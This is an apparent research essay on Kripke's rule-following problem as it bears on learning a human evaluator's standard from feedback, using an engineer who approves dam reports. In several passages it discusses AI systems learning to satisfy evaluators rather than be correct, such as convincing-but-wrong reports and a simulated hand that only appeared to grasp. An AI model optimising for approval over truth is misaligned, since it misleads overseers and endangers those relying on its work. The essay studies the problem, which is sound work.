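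Lewis made a similar argument in 1983. Imagine two possible futures in which the engineer sees and does the same things. In one, a dam she approved holds long after her death, and in the other it bursts. If an interpreter swaps the two futures' places in her beliefs and desires, so that each gets the probability and desirability she gave the other, the new interpretation explains her behaviour equally well. Her behaviour therefore also fits the hypothesis that she wants everything she never sees to go badly wrong. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from her behaviour what she wants from reports she can't check.

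Lewis's solution is to interpret people charitably, as having beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with their life. Naturalness is part of this, and it excludes the engineer's supposed desire to sign the reports on a particular list. But wanting dams to burst is just as natural, in Lewis's sense, as wanting them to hold. To exclude that desire, we have to judge what a person could sensibly want, which is also a normative assumption.

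### What is true and what she would accept

A report is correct if its claims are true. Correctness seems a more natural property than satisfying the engineer, which depends on one person's memory, patience and taste in prose. Dams whose reports satisfied her may have nothing else in common, whereas dams that really can hold more water share something that explains what they will do in a flood.

However, "as it says they are" leaves a lot out. A report's meaning depends on its words, whose meanings depend on how people use them. In the vocabulary of physics, a definition of "correct report" might have to cover both the dam and the human use of language, while a definition of "satisfies the engineer" would only have to describe the engineer. If we measure naturalness by the length of such definitions, correctness might even be the less natural rule.

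The satisfaction rule can also be the shorter program for a particular learner. Suppose the satisfaction rule takes 900 bits to write from scratch and the correctness rule takes 700. If 600 of the 900 bits describe how people read and reason, and the learner already has a model of this, the satisfaction rule adds only 300 bits. A learner that also has a good model of dams may save as much or more on the correctness rule. Which rule is shorter therefore depends on what the learner already contains, much as the size of the predictor affected the complexity penalties that researchers considered for reporters. Training the system on more novels could make the satisfaction rule shorter, but it would be strange if that changed the engineer's real standard.

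These comparisons matter only if the rules fit the engineer's thoughts and behaviour equally well. On Lewis's view, naturalness is one consideration among several, and evidence that she intended something less natural can outweigh it. Her anger at a consultant who hid an error from her is better evidence for the correctness rule than any count of bits. Naturalness can then have the smaller role of excluding "approve correct reports, except those about dams built after 2060", a rule that is consistent with everything she has said and done.

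### Do evaluative words have natural referents?

No fact about the dam determines whether the plan that trades farmland against flood protection is good. But being a good plan might be a natural property, and words like "good" might refer to it even when people misapply them.

Philosophers discuss this idea through a thought experiment about two planets. People on both planets use the word "right" to guide and criticise what they do, but they apply it by different standards. They seem to disagree about what is right, rather than just talk about different things. Mark van Roojen suggested in 2006 that a sufficiently natural moral property could explain this, because both groups would be referring to it despite their different standards. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson developed the suggestion in 2016.

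Suppose farmers in the valley approve plans that flood up to 10 fields per life saved, and people in the town approve up to 20. If "good plan" refers to a single natural property, at least one group is wrong about a plan that floods 15 fields per life saved. There would be a fact about how the standard extends, even if nobody in the valley had ever thought of it.

Pruss (2014) argues that if the only fundamental properties are those of microphysics, a definition of "wrong" in terms of them would be extremely complicated. Many different definitions, about equally complicated, would probably fit our use of the word about equally well. Naturalness would then leave the meaning of "wrong" largely open. The same problem arises on a small scale in the valley, where a rule that allows 10 fields is no more complicated than one that allows 20.

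A defender can coherently reply that moral properties are natural because of their role in ethical explanation, however distant they are from physics. But finding out which exchange rate between fields and lives is natural in this sense would take moral argument, so the appeal to naturalness wouldn't settle the disagreement among the people in the valley.

### Do different learners find the same abstractions?

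Even if naturalness doesn't make a rule correct, it may affect which rules systems learn. John Wentworth proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because the world can be summarised in those terms. For example, a town downstream of a dam is affected by an enormous number of water molecules, but almost everything that matters to the people there depends on a few quantities, such as the reservoir's level and the rate of flow, so anyone predicting what will happen to the town has good reason to track them.

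Wentworth and David Lorell gave a mathematical version in 2025. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times. Once you know the bias, seeing the first 500 tosses doesn't help you predict the last 500, and you could estimate the bias well from either half alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a hidden quantity with these two features a *natural latent*. They proved that, under certain conditions, if two learners make the same predictions, one learner can translate its natural latents into terms the other already has. This would help with the vault example, where the predictor's variables might have no simple translation into human ones.

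Some experiments support the hypothesis. Rishi Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that they could translate between different language models' numerical representations of text without any examples of the same text encoded by both models. This suggests that the models organise meanings in similar ways. But the models learn from similar collections of human writing, so the similarity may come partly from that writing rather than from the world it describes.

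Results from 2026 show that a model can have a concept without relying on it. When Canavan and colleagues looked for truth inside a language model, most of their methods were easily thrown off by whether someone agreed with a statement. The model may well represent both truth and agreement, and both are useful for predicting text. "What convinces people" could easily be a natural abstraction too. If different learners all acquire this concept as well as truth, their convergence is no reason to extend the engineer's approval by one rather than the other.

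Lewis also warned against defining natural properties as the ones that happen to feature in people's thoughts. By the same reasoning, if every AI system extended her approval by the satisfaction rule, developers would discover a lot about how the systems learn, but that agreement wouldn't make report 10 a good report.

Shared concepts would still make it easier to give instructions. If the engineer says she wants reports approved only when the dam would really hold, and the system has the concept of a dam holding, her words can refer to that concept. The people in the valley could specify 10 fields or 20 equally clearly, but they would first have to decide which they want.

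## Do norms or a shared practice fix the extension?

The engineer would call report 10 bad because one of its calculations is wrong. If asked what makes correctness her standard, she might say that it just is. Some philosophers think she would be right to stop there. They hold that facts about what people mean, or about which response is appropriate, are basic, and that Kripke's sceptic should not expect other facts to underlie them. Others look for the standard in shared practices, such as teaching one another, correcting mistakes and holding each other to their word.

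### Meaning as a basic fact

Kripke's sceptic rejects one candidate fact after another and concludes that nothing made "plus" mean addition. *Non-reductionists* reply that the fact may simply be that you meant addition, and that this needn't consist in anything else. In *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), Boghossian argues that Kripke could exclude this answer only by showing that the natural sciences describe every real property, or that something is wrong with meaning in particular. Kripke shows neither, though he does find it mysterious that a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many sums. Boghossian answers that all general thoughts are like this. The belief that no dam lasts for ever concerns dams you will never hear of, yet this doesn't usually make us doubt that you can hold it.

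John McDowell and Barry Stroud think the sceptic's problem rests on a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell blames the assumption that whatever is in your mind needs an interpretation before it can fit one answer and not another. Without that assumption, the regress of interpretations never starts. Stroud thinks the sceptic is asking for something impossible, namely facts that a person could recognise without understanding any language and then use to work out what to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that we can give up this demand and still ask what makes it possible for words to have standards of correct use. That seems fair, since someone can want to know how meaning arises without hoping to learn a first language from the answer.

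Miller (2024), in *Wittgenstein and the possibility of meaning*, describes the basic fact in more detail. To understand an expression is to intend to exercise your ability to use it according to a certain standard. It is a primitive fact about you that your intention concerns addition and not quaddition. You acquired the ability through training, and people are similar enough that nearly everyone who gets this training learns the same thing.

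Boghossian (2005), in *Rules, Meaning and Intention*, argues that following a rule can't always consist in acting on an intention. Suppose you intend to answer every email as soon as it arrives. To act on this, you have to notice that an email has arrived and infer that you should answer it. But drawing that inference means following another rule, which takes you from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". If following that rule also took an intention, you would need a further inference to apply it, and so on without end. Miller replies that a trained person needs no inference between accepting a rule and applying it. A dam keeper who sees the water at the red line just opens the gate. This stops the regress, but only by relying on the idea of training in a practice, which Miller doesn't think philosophy can explain in simpler terms.

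If it is a basic fact that the engineer's standard is correctness, the satisfaction rule is excluded, however well it predicts her verdicts. But this gives a developer no way to discover that fact. Boghossian argued in 2015 that if meanings are determinate, they don't depend entirely on facts of other kinds. Two engineers could then have the same brains, histories and dispositions but different standards, and no experiment could tell them apart. Other non-reductionists, such as William Child, don't go this far.

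A basic fact doesn't have to be hidden. Electric charge may be basic, and physicists measure it by its effects. Similarly, a developer can treat the engineer's anger at a dishonest consultant as an effect of her standard. But physicists know the laws that connect charge to its effects, whereas Boghossian admits that non-reductionists have serious difficulty explaining how an irreducible meaning could cause anything. So the developer would keep collecting the same evidence as before, with no better explanation of why it is evidence.

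Non-reductionism also gives no way to tell when there is a basic fact to find. A farmer could claim that the engineer's standard allows a plan to flood ten fields per life saved, and someone from the town could say twenty. If each called their number a basic fact about the engineer, neither could point to anything that would convince the other.

### Letting her best judgement decide

Crispin Wright holds that your best judgement about what you intend *determines* what you intend. He means this to explain how you can know your intentions directly, even though they commit you in situations you have never considered. Boghossian compares this to fashion. A coat is fashionable because the right people think it is, and they don't find this out by examining the coat.

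Boghossian objects that thoughts in general can't get their content in this way, because a judgement has to be about something before it can determine anything. When the engineer judges that she means to approve only correct reports, her judgement must already be about correctness. Wright takes the notion of judgement as basic, so his view doesn't answer a sceptic who doubts that judgements have any content. But it can still help a developer who has set that sceptic aside, because if "correct" already means correct, a judgement that uses the concept can settle which standard the engineer intends.

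However, her answer may depend on the question. If someone asks whether she would want to approve a report that was wrong but convincing, she will say no, which excludes the satisfaction rule. If they ask whether a report that no one can check should ever get approval, she may say no again, which excludes the correctness rule. If they ask whether she would turn down a correct report that could save a town, just because it was too long, she may hesitate. On Wright's view, she has final authority about her own intention, but that can't produce a single standard if her considered judgements conflict.

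Wright (2012) separates the question of which rule you have been following from the question of what that rule requires in a new case. The engineer has authority mostly over the first. She can know that her standard is correctness without knowing that it requires her to reject report 10, but she can work that out by arithmetic. If her rule for plans is to choose whatever is best for the valley, she may understand the rule fully and still be unable to determine, from arithmetic or from knowledge of her own intentions, whether it permits a plan that floods 15 fields per life saved.

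### A sense of what comes next

In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg (2011) looks for something more basic than meaning that still involves a standard. Her example is a child who has learned to count by twos by copying other people. After 40, the child says "42", and someone asks whether she should have said "43" instead. She can't cite the rule "add two", and may not even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", but she insists that 42 comes next.

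For Ginsborg, the child is claiming that her answer is appropriate given what she said before, and this claim doesn't rest on any rule she has in mind. Kripke assumed that you can say you ought to answer 125 only if you can first show that you meant addition. Ginsborg reverses the order. On her view, to mean addition is to be disposed to give answers like 125 *and* to take them to be appropriate, given your earlier ones. The second part distinguishes you from a grain of salt, which is disposed to dissolve in water but doesn't take dissolving to be appropriate.

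One objection is that even if someone finds a pattern of answers appropriate, the pattern could still fit several meanings, just as the answers alone did. Alexander Miller also argues in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* that there is no reason to prefer Ginsborg's view to Stroud's or McDowell's.

Extending the view to approval raises a more specific problem, because report 10 would then be a good report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ginsborg holds that the correct applications of an expression are the ones you are disposed to regard as appropriate. The engineer would approve report 10, and her approval would seem as appropriate to her as "42" seems to the child. The child's confidence reassures us because we can count too and know she is right, but Wittgenstein's pupil is just as confident when he wrongly continues the series with 1004 and 1008.

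### Does a standard tell anyone what to do?

Ginsborg uses norms to explain meaning. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss distinguish this from the claim that norms *follow* from meaning, which philosophers have debated since Kripke's book appeared. Daniel Whiting defends a moderate form of that claim. On his view, if "horse" means horse, you may apply the word to horses and ought not to apply it to anything else, though other considerations can override both. Critics reply that an actor can call a cow a horse on stage without violating any duty. Claudine Verheggen takes a middle position, on which meanings have implications for what you should do, but only given your aims.

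The critics' view makes little difference to which reports meet the engineer's standard, because a standard can divide reports into good and bad without obliging anyone to follow it. But if the critics are right, a developer needs a separate reason to build a system around the engineer's standard, such as the danger to people below the dam. If her standard were that reports should please her employer, it would divide reports just as definitely, but the dam's operators should ignore that standard.

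### Agreement with other engineers

In the *sceptical solution* he proposes on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up looking for a fact that constitutes meaning. He asks instead when we are entitled to say that someone means addition, and what use it is to say so. Roughly, we say it of Jones if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially on simple sums, and if his mistakes aren't bizarre. Saying it helps us decide whom to deal with. If you want to buy five apples, for example, you need a grocer who counts as you do. Kripke adds that we can't make sense of Jones being wrong if we consider him on his own, because only disagreement with other people gives us grounds for saying he is wrong.

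Boghossian doubts that other people play such an essential part. If I knew I was drunk or senile, I wouldn't require Jones to agree with me before I said that he could add. I would require him to agree with the answers I give when I am reliable, which are the sums. Mentioning my answers is then unnecessary, and we could just say that Jones means addition if he has mostly given the sum.

The same is true of the engineer's profession. Her colleagues will say that she judges reports by their correctness if her verdicts on short reports match theirs. But they wouldn't test her against their own verdicts on long reports, because those are unreliable too. So the sceptical solution describes how engineers talk about one another's standards for reports they can check, but they have no comparable habit for the rest.

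On a bolder view, the correct verdict is whatever the community is disposed to give. Wright defended a view like this about language in 1980. Boghossian objects that communities make mistakes as predictably as individuals do. If a cow on a dark night looks enough like a horse to fool you, it would also fool 17,000 people like you. On the community view, "horse" would then have to mean *horse or horsey-looking cow*. Similarly, if one engineer who only reads the report misses the error on page 2,311, a thousand others who do the same will probably miss it too. On this view, their agreement would make the satisfaction rule correct for the whole profession, even though it would not make the dam any safer.

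Even if having a language requires dealing with other people, the engineer's standard need not be theirs. Verheggen distinguishes the view that you must mean what your community means from the weaker view, which Verheggen defends, that you must have used words to communicate with others. On the weaker view, the engineer could have learned from her colleagues how to speak and check reports and still have a stricter standard than any of them.

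### Is it coherent to deny that there are facts about meaning?

Many philosophers argue that the sceptical solution fails for a deeper reason, which is that nobody can consistently deny that there are facts about meaning. The argument is simplest against an *error theory*, which says that every statement that a sentence means something is false. This leads back to the paradox about the sceptic's radical conclusion, because if no sentence means anything, statements about meaning can't be false either.

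As Miller notes in *What is the Sceptical Solution?* (2020), many commentators read Kripke's proposal as a different view, *non-factualism*, which holds that statements about meaning are neither true nor false because, like "Hurrah!", they don't try to state facts. Boghossian argues that this is also unstable. To say that some meaningful statements don't state facts, we have to treat truth as a real property that other statements can have, and whether a statement has it should then be a matter of fact. But whether a statement is true depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about truth. The non-factualist therefore has to say both that truth is a real property and that it isn't.

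The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention truth. Suppose Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!" This doesn't state a fact, but it still has a correct use. It might be correct if Glenn plans to write a fugue. Or it might be correct if he plans to write a fugue and it is before a certain date, or plans to write a *novel* and it is after that date. Something has to rule out the second possibility, and that would be a fact about correct use, but the non-factualist denied that there are such facts.

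Anandi Hattiangadi makes a similar objection to Allan Gibbard, who in 2012 proposed treating statements about meaning as some philosophers treat moral statements. Those philosophers explain a moral statement by the state of mind it expresses, such as a plan. She argues that this assumes there are facts about what a plan is a plan to do, which we can't assume if those are the facts in doubt. Gibbard replies by comparing meaning with goodness. Even if being good consists in being pleasurable, which is a natural property, the claim that it does is still an ethical claim, and might express an attitude rather than state a fact. In the same way, meaning something might consist in a natural property, although the claim that it does isn't a claim of natural science.

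If that reply works, it removes the contradiction but leaves a developer with a choice. Suppose one developer says the engineer's standard is whatever she would approve after a year of checking, and another says it is whatever her profession would approve. On a view like Gibbard's, each is partly recommending how to treat her approval, so observing her more closely might not settle the disagreement.

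The charge of incoherence applies only to someone who denies that there are any facts about meaning. One can coherently say that "field", "life" and "plan" have definite meanings but that nothing about the engineer determines how many fields she should trade for a life. So the argument can't show that her approval has a correct extension to every output.

### What signing a report commits her to

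Robert Brandom explains meaning by what people hold one another to. Understanding a claim means knowing what someone who makes it is committed to and what would entitle them to make it. If you say that the dam will hold, you are committed to denying that it will burst, and a good set of calculations might entitle you to say it. These commitments and entitlements come from people's attitudes to one another, such as their willingness to demand reasons. Critics object that if we describe speech as noises that people may or may not make in certain circumstances, different interpretations could still fit all the permissions and prohibitions.

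Whether or not this works for language in general, it describes approval rather well. When the engineer signs a report, she commits herself to its being right. If an error turns up ten years later, her colleagues will say she was wrong to approve it, even if nobody could have found the error at the time. This supports the correctness rule. But they also won't think she is entitled to sign a report she couldn't check, even if it turns out to be right. This supports the short-and-correct rule.

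One of the two rules may therefore determine whether a report is good, and the other whether she is entitled to sign it. Report 8, which is correct and convincing but too long to check, is a good report that she isn't entitled to sign. A developer who asks her only to approve or reject it will get one verdict for both questions, and could easily misread a refusal to sign as a judgement that the report is bad.

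### How people correct one another

Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, imagines how creatures like us could have come to follow rules. At first they merely respond to things of the same kind, as a pigeon can learn to peck at triangular doors. When they begin to hunt together, each has to know what the others are after, so they have to think about kinds of animal and not just particular animals. They might call one kind "tigroo". At this stage, if two of them disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo, they may still just give up and go their separate ways.

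This changes when they start to teach one another. A teacher and a learner assume that they are talking about the same kind of animal, so if they disagree, they conclude that one of them has made a mistake, perhaps because of distance or poor light. To find out who is wrong, they ask other people and accept the majority's answer. They do this because someone who disagrees with everyone else probably didn't see the animal clearly, not because they want to get along. In time they learn to recognise the conditions that cause mistakes and no longer need to ask others. If a disagreement persists, they may decide that "tigroo" isn't defined for such animals.

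Boghossian objected in 2005 to an earlier version of Pettit's theory on the grounds that we can't say which conditions are good for judging until we know what people are judging. For example, you see the shape of a large object best from some distance and its texture best from close up. Attempts to define normal conditions for the engineer met the same difficulty. To call a quick reading of a report a bad condition, we have to assume that she is aiming at correctness.

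Engineers have some independent evidence that a report's correctness doesn't depend only on their colleagues' agreement, because events can also show that they were wrong. When a dam bursts after a favourable report, they say that the report was wrong, even if everyone who read it was satisfied. Their practice therefore already treats reports as right or wrong even when nobody could check them at the time of writing.

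But a practice can correct a mistake only if someone eventually notices it. In report 10, someone might notice because a colleague comes across page 2,311 or because the dam fails. If the robber's screen in the vault is good enough, no one may ever learn that the diamond is gone, so the viewers can't learn from their mistake. People couldn't learn from a flood that 15 fields per life was the wrong exchange rate. Some people in the valley might come to regret the rate and others might not, but neither group would have caught the other in an error like a misread animal or a wrong sum.

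### Is training on feedback a way of joining a practice?

Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, apply Wittgenstein's ideas about practice directly to AI. They argue that instructions never fully determine how to follow them, and that people usually follow them in similar ways because they share psychological traits, social groups and a culture. "Leave the room and don't leave the room" sounds like a contradiction, but someone with the right background might understand it as a request to stay in their seat and let their mind wander. Adding definitions and exceptions helps, but it doesn't end the regress of interpretations, because the additions need interpreting too.

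Perez Escobar and Sarikaya therefore propose training that connects commands with how particular people carry them out in particular circumstances. In one method, the system watches people give and follow commands. In another, the system acts, trainers say whether the result is satisfactory, and the system learns how their answers vary with their backgrounds. A third method is to build different systems for people with different backgrounds. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya don't test these methods, and say the methods would benefit from experiments.

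They recommend that trainers not explain their verdicts, because the system could misread the explanations too. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 suggest this may be a mistake, because the model improved much more when its training responses gave reasons as well as the right action. However, those reasons were in the assistant's own responses, not in trainers' comments, so the experiments don't test the recommendation directly.

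Whether a system trained on feedback joins a human practice depends on what joining requires. An apprentice engineer starts by copying her teacher's verdicts, but she also learns that her teacher can be wrong. If she finds an error in a report her teacher approved, she can point it out, and both will accept that the report should have failed. Simple training on ratings has no such step, so it is closer to how the pigeon learns than to how the apprentice does. When people approved the simulated robot hand that was only in front of the ball, their approval counted as the right answer, and a system that departed from it would have scored badly.

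Debate is more like an apprenticeship, because a system can show the engineer an error in a report she has approved. The relevant questions for report 10 are whether the system exposes errors that she would have missed, including errors in its own work, and whether she can confirm them. We don't need to settle whether the system understands the practice as a person would.

Perez Escobar and Sarikaya acknowledge a limit that affects all their methods. In a situation nobody anticipated, there is no established way to follow the rule, so there may be no standard for calling a response a mistake. They think people have an advantage here because they can reconsider a rule on the spot, while machines only process symbols in fixed ways. That contrast seems overstated for today's language models, which can also adapt an instruction to unfamiliar circumstances. The harder problem is that a human and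 a machine could each adapt it sensibly and reach different answers.

### Settling the standard as cases arise

Perhaps the answer did not exist in advance. George Wilson suggests that what we mean by a word is "something that gets settled only over the course of time". Wilson rejects the view that people first pick out a property and attach a word to it, and that the property then settles every future use. On Wilson's view, the engineer's approval could have a definite standard for short reports today and acquire one for some new kinds of output later, as she and others deal with them.

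In 1982 another philosopher, Mark Wilson, illustrated this with a story about islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. They call it a bird if they first see one flying overhead, but a house if they first find one crashed in the jungle with the crew living inside. Either way, they believe they are using the old word as they always have, and nobody objects. Nothing in their earlier use of "bird" or "house" made one answer right and the other wrong, and which one they give depends on how they happen to first encounter an aeroplane.

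An office of engineers could extend the word "approved" in the same way. Suppose the first report too long for them to check is a minor update to one they checked in full, written by an AI system with an excellent record. They might approve it, and go on to approve other long reports from systems with good records. If the first such report instead recommends something drastic, they might refuse to approve it and make a habit of refusing. In both cases they could sincerely say they were applying the same standard as always.

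Critics have objected that George Wilson's view collapses into subjectivism, because if later verdicts determine what people meant, it seems that whatever they go on to say will be right. Miller objects that the sceptic can raise the original question again about whatever is supposed to settle the meaning over time. The first objection would be decisive if the view applied to report 10. The engineers can't make a wrong calculation right by approving it, now or later, because they are already committed to treating wrong calculations as mistakes. But the objection is less troubling in cases like the islanders', where existing commitments leave more than one answer open. The islanders could call the aeroplane a "bird" or a "house" without being wrong, though they couldn't have called it a "fish" without changing what they meant by that word.

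If some extensions of approval are like this, then extending it is partly a decision. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya give an example from chess. Suppose players have a minute for each move, and one of them accidentally knocks over some pieces. If the rules don't cover whether the time spent putting them back counts, someone has to decide, and the decision may become a new rule with gaps of its own. Courts do something similar when they apply old laws to new technology. Their decisions aren't arbitrary, because judges have to respect earlier cases and give reasons, but these requirements may still allow more than one ruling.

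A decision of this kind also needs someone entitled to make it. An arbiter's ruling counts, and a spectator's doesn't, because the players accepted the arbiter before the game. The engineer has authority over whether a calculation is sound because she knows how to check it, but that doesn't entitle her to decide how many farms a family in the valley should lose to protect a stranger in the town. The developer has even less claim to decide this, but will do so in practice if nobody else does, because a reward model trained on the engineer's verdicts will score the plan even if nobody has noticed there was a decision to make.

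## How far can added assumptions narrow the choice, and how should a system act on what remains?

To avoid unknowingly leaving that decision to a reward model, a developer first has to know which ways of extending the engineer's approval are consistent with her verdicts. The mathematical model that Lang and Forré use gives an exact answer, but only if the developer accepts its assumptions about how people evaluate things. Each assumption rules out some of these extensions, but several may remain when a system has to act.

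### Values that feedback can't detect

The numbers r₁, r₂ and so on are the values that the human gives to the features of an AI's behaviour. For each behaviour x, the numbers λ₁(x), λ₂(x) and so on say how strongly those features are really present. The true value of the behaviour is

G(x) = λ₁(x)·r₁ + λ₂(x)·r₂ + …

But people respond to what they believe, which may be wrong. Someone who sees an observation o, such as a video or a report, believes that the features are present to the degrees ε₁(o), ε₂(o) and so on, and gives the feedback

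F(o) = ε₁(o)·r₁ + ε₂(o)·r₂ + …

Lang and Forré suppose that the developer knows the true features, the beliefs and all the feedback, but not the values r. The developer can look for values that would produce that feedback, but may find more than one set.

If two sets of values produce the same feedback, the difference between them is *undetectable*, because it adds nothing to the feedback on any observation. Undetectable differences matter only if they change the true value of some behaviour. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity in G consists of exactly those changes. In symbols,

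ambiguity = Λ(ker E),

where ker E is the set of undetectable differences and Λ is the map that turns values for features into values for behaviours.

Suppose the engineer cares about at most two features of a report, "looks finished" and "is correct", each either present (1) or absent (0). Every report she has checked so far had both, and she scored each report 2. If r₁ and r₂ are the values she places on the two features, the developer learns only that r₁ + r₂ = 2. The values (2, 0) and (0, 2) both fit, and so do (1, 1) and (5, −3).

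| Report | Looks finished | Is correct | Value if r = (2, 0) | Value if r = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Polished but wrong | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rough but correct | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

One checkable case is enough to settle this. If the engineer finds a mistake in a short, polished report and gives it 0, then r₁ must be 0 and r₂ must be 2. This also determines the value of a rough but correct report, although she has never seen one.

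In general, if any values are possible, the ambiguity vanishes exactly when the human's beliefs *span* the true features. This means we can get the true features of every possible behaviour by multiplying the human's beliefs about various observations by numbers and adding the results. From the belief (1, 1) alone, we can get only pairs of equal numbers, such as (3, 3). If we also have (1, 0), we can get every pair. For example, subtracting (1, 0) from (1, 1) gives (0, 1).

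The assumptions can let a system infer a lot from a little feedback. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice scores four stories, and the developer knows that only four features matter to her.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
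| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Let n be the value of a non-linear plot and m the value of moral lessons. Story 2 shows that n + m = 1, and story 4 that 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1. The other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four scores determine how much Alice would like any story with any mixture of these features, but without the model we could not infer anything from them about a fifth story.

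### Learning from mistaken verdicts

Feedback can be useful even when the evaluator is wrong, if the developer knows what the evaluator believed. In another example, a programmer reviews pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. If the programmer never notices a flaw in any of the code, the feedback is consistent with the programmer placing any value on security flaws, even a positive one. But if the programmer notices a flaw in just one other piece, the ambiguity disappears. The developer can then interpret the approval of the flawed code as approval of code the programmer thought was safe.

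In the same way, the engineer's approval of report 10 needn't count in favour of wrong reports. She thought it was correct, so her approval is evidence that she values correct reports. On this model, an evaluator must sometimes recognise each kind of flaw that could matter, but doesn't have to catch every error.

This doesn't yet exclude the satisfaction rule, because the engineer can never believe that the report she is reading satisfies her but is wrong.

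However, Lang and Forré also allow observations to be simulated situations that probe a person's opinion. The developer could describe a report that fully satisfied the engineer until a colleague found a fatal error in it, and ask her what that report was worth. If she says it was worthless, the developer has learned something that her verdicts on reports in front of her could not show, however many she gave. This assumes that she understands the description in the ordinary way, which a developer who has set the general sceptic aside can accept. It also assumes that she would care about the same things in a real case.

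### Assumptions in place of evidence

A developer can also reduce the ambiguity by excluding some values in advance. Suppose Alice never scores story 3, so we have no evidence about how she values scariness. If we know that a child's value for scariness is always the exact opposite of their value for moral lessons, we can still work out that Alice's value for scariness is 1. In the formula, the set of undetectable differences shrinks to those the assumption allows.

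Lang and Forré also describe a simulated hand that moves around a grid of two rows and two columns and can press a button. The person watching sees the grid from below and so can't tell the rows apart. Some possible values reward pressing the button in one arrangement of hand and button and penalise it equally in the mirror image, where the rows are swapped. The person considers both arrangements equally likely, so the reward and the penalty cancel out in the feedback. We can exclude these values by assuming that the person doesn't care which way up the scene is.

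That assumption is easy to accept, and similar ones would exclude many rules like quus. An assumption that chooses between the engineer's more plausible rules is harder to justify. If we assume that a polished appearance has no value in itself, the values must be (0, 2), even without a case that separates the two features, but it is equally valid mathematically to assume that correctness has no value in itself and derive (2, 0). Armstrong and Mindermann's "normative assumptions" have the same role, and the theorem doesn't establish which of them are true.

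The model also assumes that values are *linear*, so each additional unit of a feature is worth the same as the last. Suppose people in the valley have judged only plans that flood up to ten fields. They subtract one point for each field and add 20 for each life saved. A rule that subtracts one point for each of the first ten fields and three for each field after that would fit all the same judgements. The two rules disagree about a plan that floods 15 fields to save one life:

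- constant cost: 20 − 15 = +5;
- rising cost: 20 − 10 − (5 × 3) = −5.

The second rule changes at a particular number, as quus does, but there could be a good reason for the change. For example, after losing ten fields, the village might have too few families left to keep its school open.

We can express the rising penalty in a linear model by adding the feature "fields flooded beyond the tenth", with a value of −2. No plan that people judged had this feature, so their feedback fits any value for it. Whether linearity excludes the second rule therefore depends on which features the model includes.

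### Which features belong to the evaluator?

Lang and Forré acknowledge that many lists of features can fit the same values and feedback. A trivial list with the single feature "goodness" always fits, but it is useless in practice because a developer would already have to know how much goodness every behaviour contains. They therefore hope for a list of meaningful features that is easier to discover than the human's values, and they call this hope a philosophical assumption.

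The developer can use a longer list than the human's own, as long as it can express everything the human's list can and the feedback leaves no ambiguity about its values. But Lang and Forré prove that the longer list always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the human's. A cautious developer who adds every feature the engineer might care about will therefore probably need more cases, or stronger assumptions, to settle the features' values.

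One practical suggestion is to replace the human's list with a language model's internal features, since earlier research suggests that many human concepts correspond to simple combinations of such features. To represent the human's beliefs, a developer could tell the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. The result would resemble a human simulator, but the developer would use it to interpret feedback, not to answer questions.

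The internal features have to reflect facts that the human doesn't know, which Lang and Forré call the most speculative part of their proposal. They wrote in 2025 that a model would have to be vastly superhuman to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge has since proved it with Claude, so the requirement now looks easier to meet. But a model that can check the engineer's calculations may still be wrong about what she believed when she signed a report.

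None of this answers Kripke's question about what makes a list of features the engineer's own. Her seven verdicts fit both a list with the feature "correct" and one with the feature "correct if short, satisfying if long". The theorem describes what we can learn about her values from her feedback once we have chosen a list. To choose between the lists, we would have to rely on the same evidence as before, such as the reasons she gives and her anger at a consultant who hid an error.

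### When concepts come apart

The model also assumes that every feature has a true strength in every possible behaviour. Suppose an AI system proposes to flood the valley's farms and replace them with floating farms on the reservoir, which would produce as much food and employ the same families. The families would still lose their land. Until now, losing a field meant losing food, work and land together, so people never had to say which of these they were counting when they counted fields. They may therefore not know how many fields the new plan destroys.

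Stuart Armstrong calls this *model splintering*, and calls extending the old concept to the new situation *concept extrapolation*. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, he explains that a concept may have one natural successor or several. A car in a new colour is obviously still a car. The old idea of temperature has at least two successors: the quantity physicists define in terms of energy and entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. Before people distinguished them, there may have been no fact about which one "temperature" meant.

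Armstrong thinks human values are often like this. In the AXRP interview, he says concepts such as safety and flourishing have no rigorous definition across all the futures that AI might create. In his view, people have fragments of values that they formed in various real and imagined situations. They don't come from one complete set of values, so there is no "true essence of human value" for an AI to discover.

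Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, contrasts values with beliefs about the world. Scientists could drop vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force, once they no longer needed it to explain anything. An AI that is supposed to prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering just because another concept makes better predictions. An AI with unlimited observation and computation could learn how the world works, but extending values also requires "moral choices that don't come free from mere observations".

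The lack of a rigorous definition doesn't by itself show that values are indeterminate. Nobody has a rigorous definition of "chair", but an ordinary kitchen chair is clearly one. Indeterminacy is more convincing for the floating farms, where the things people used to care about in a field now support different answers.

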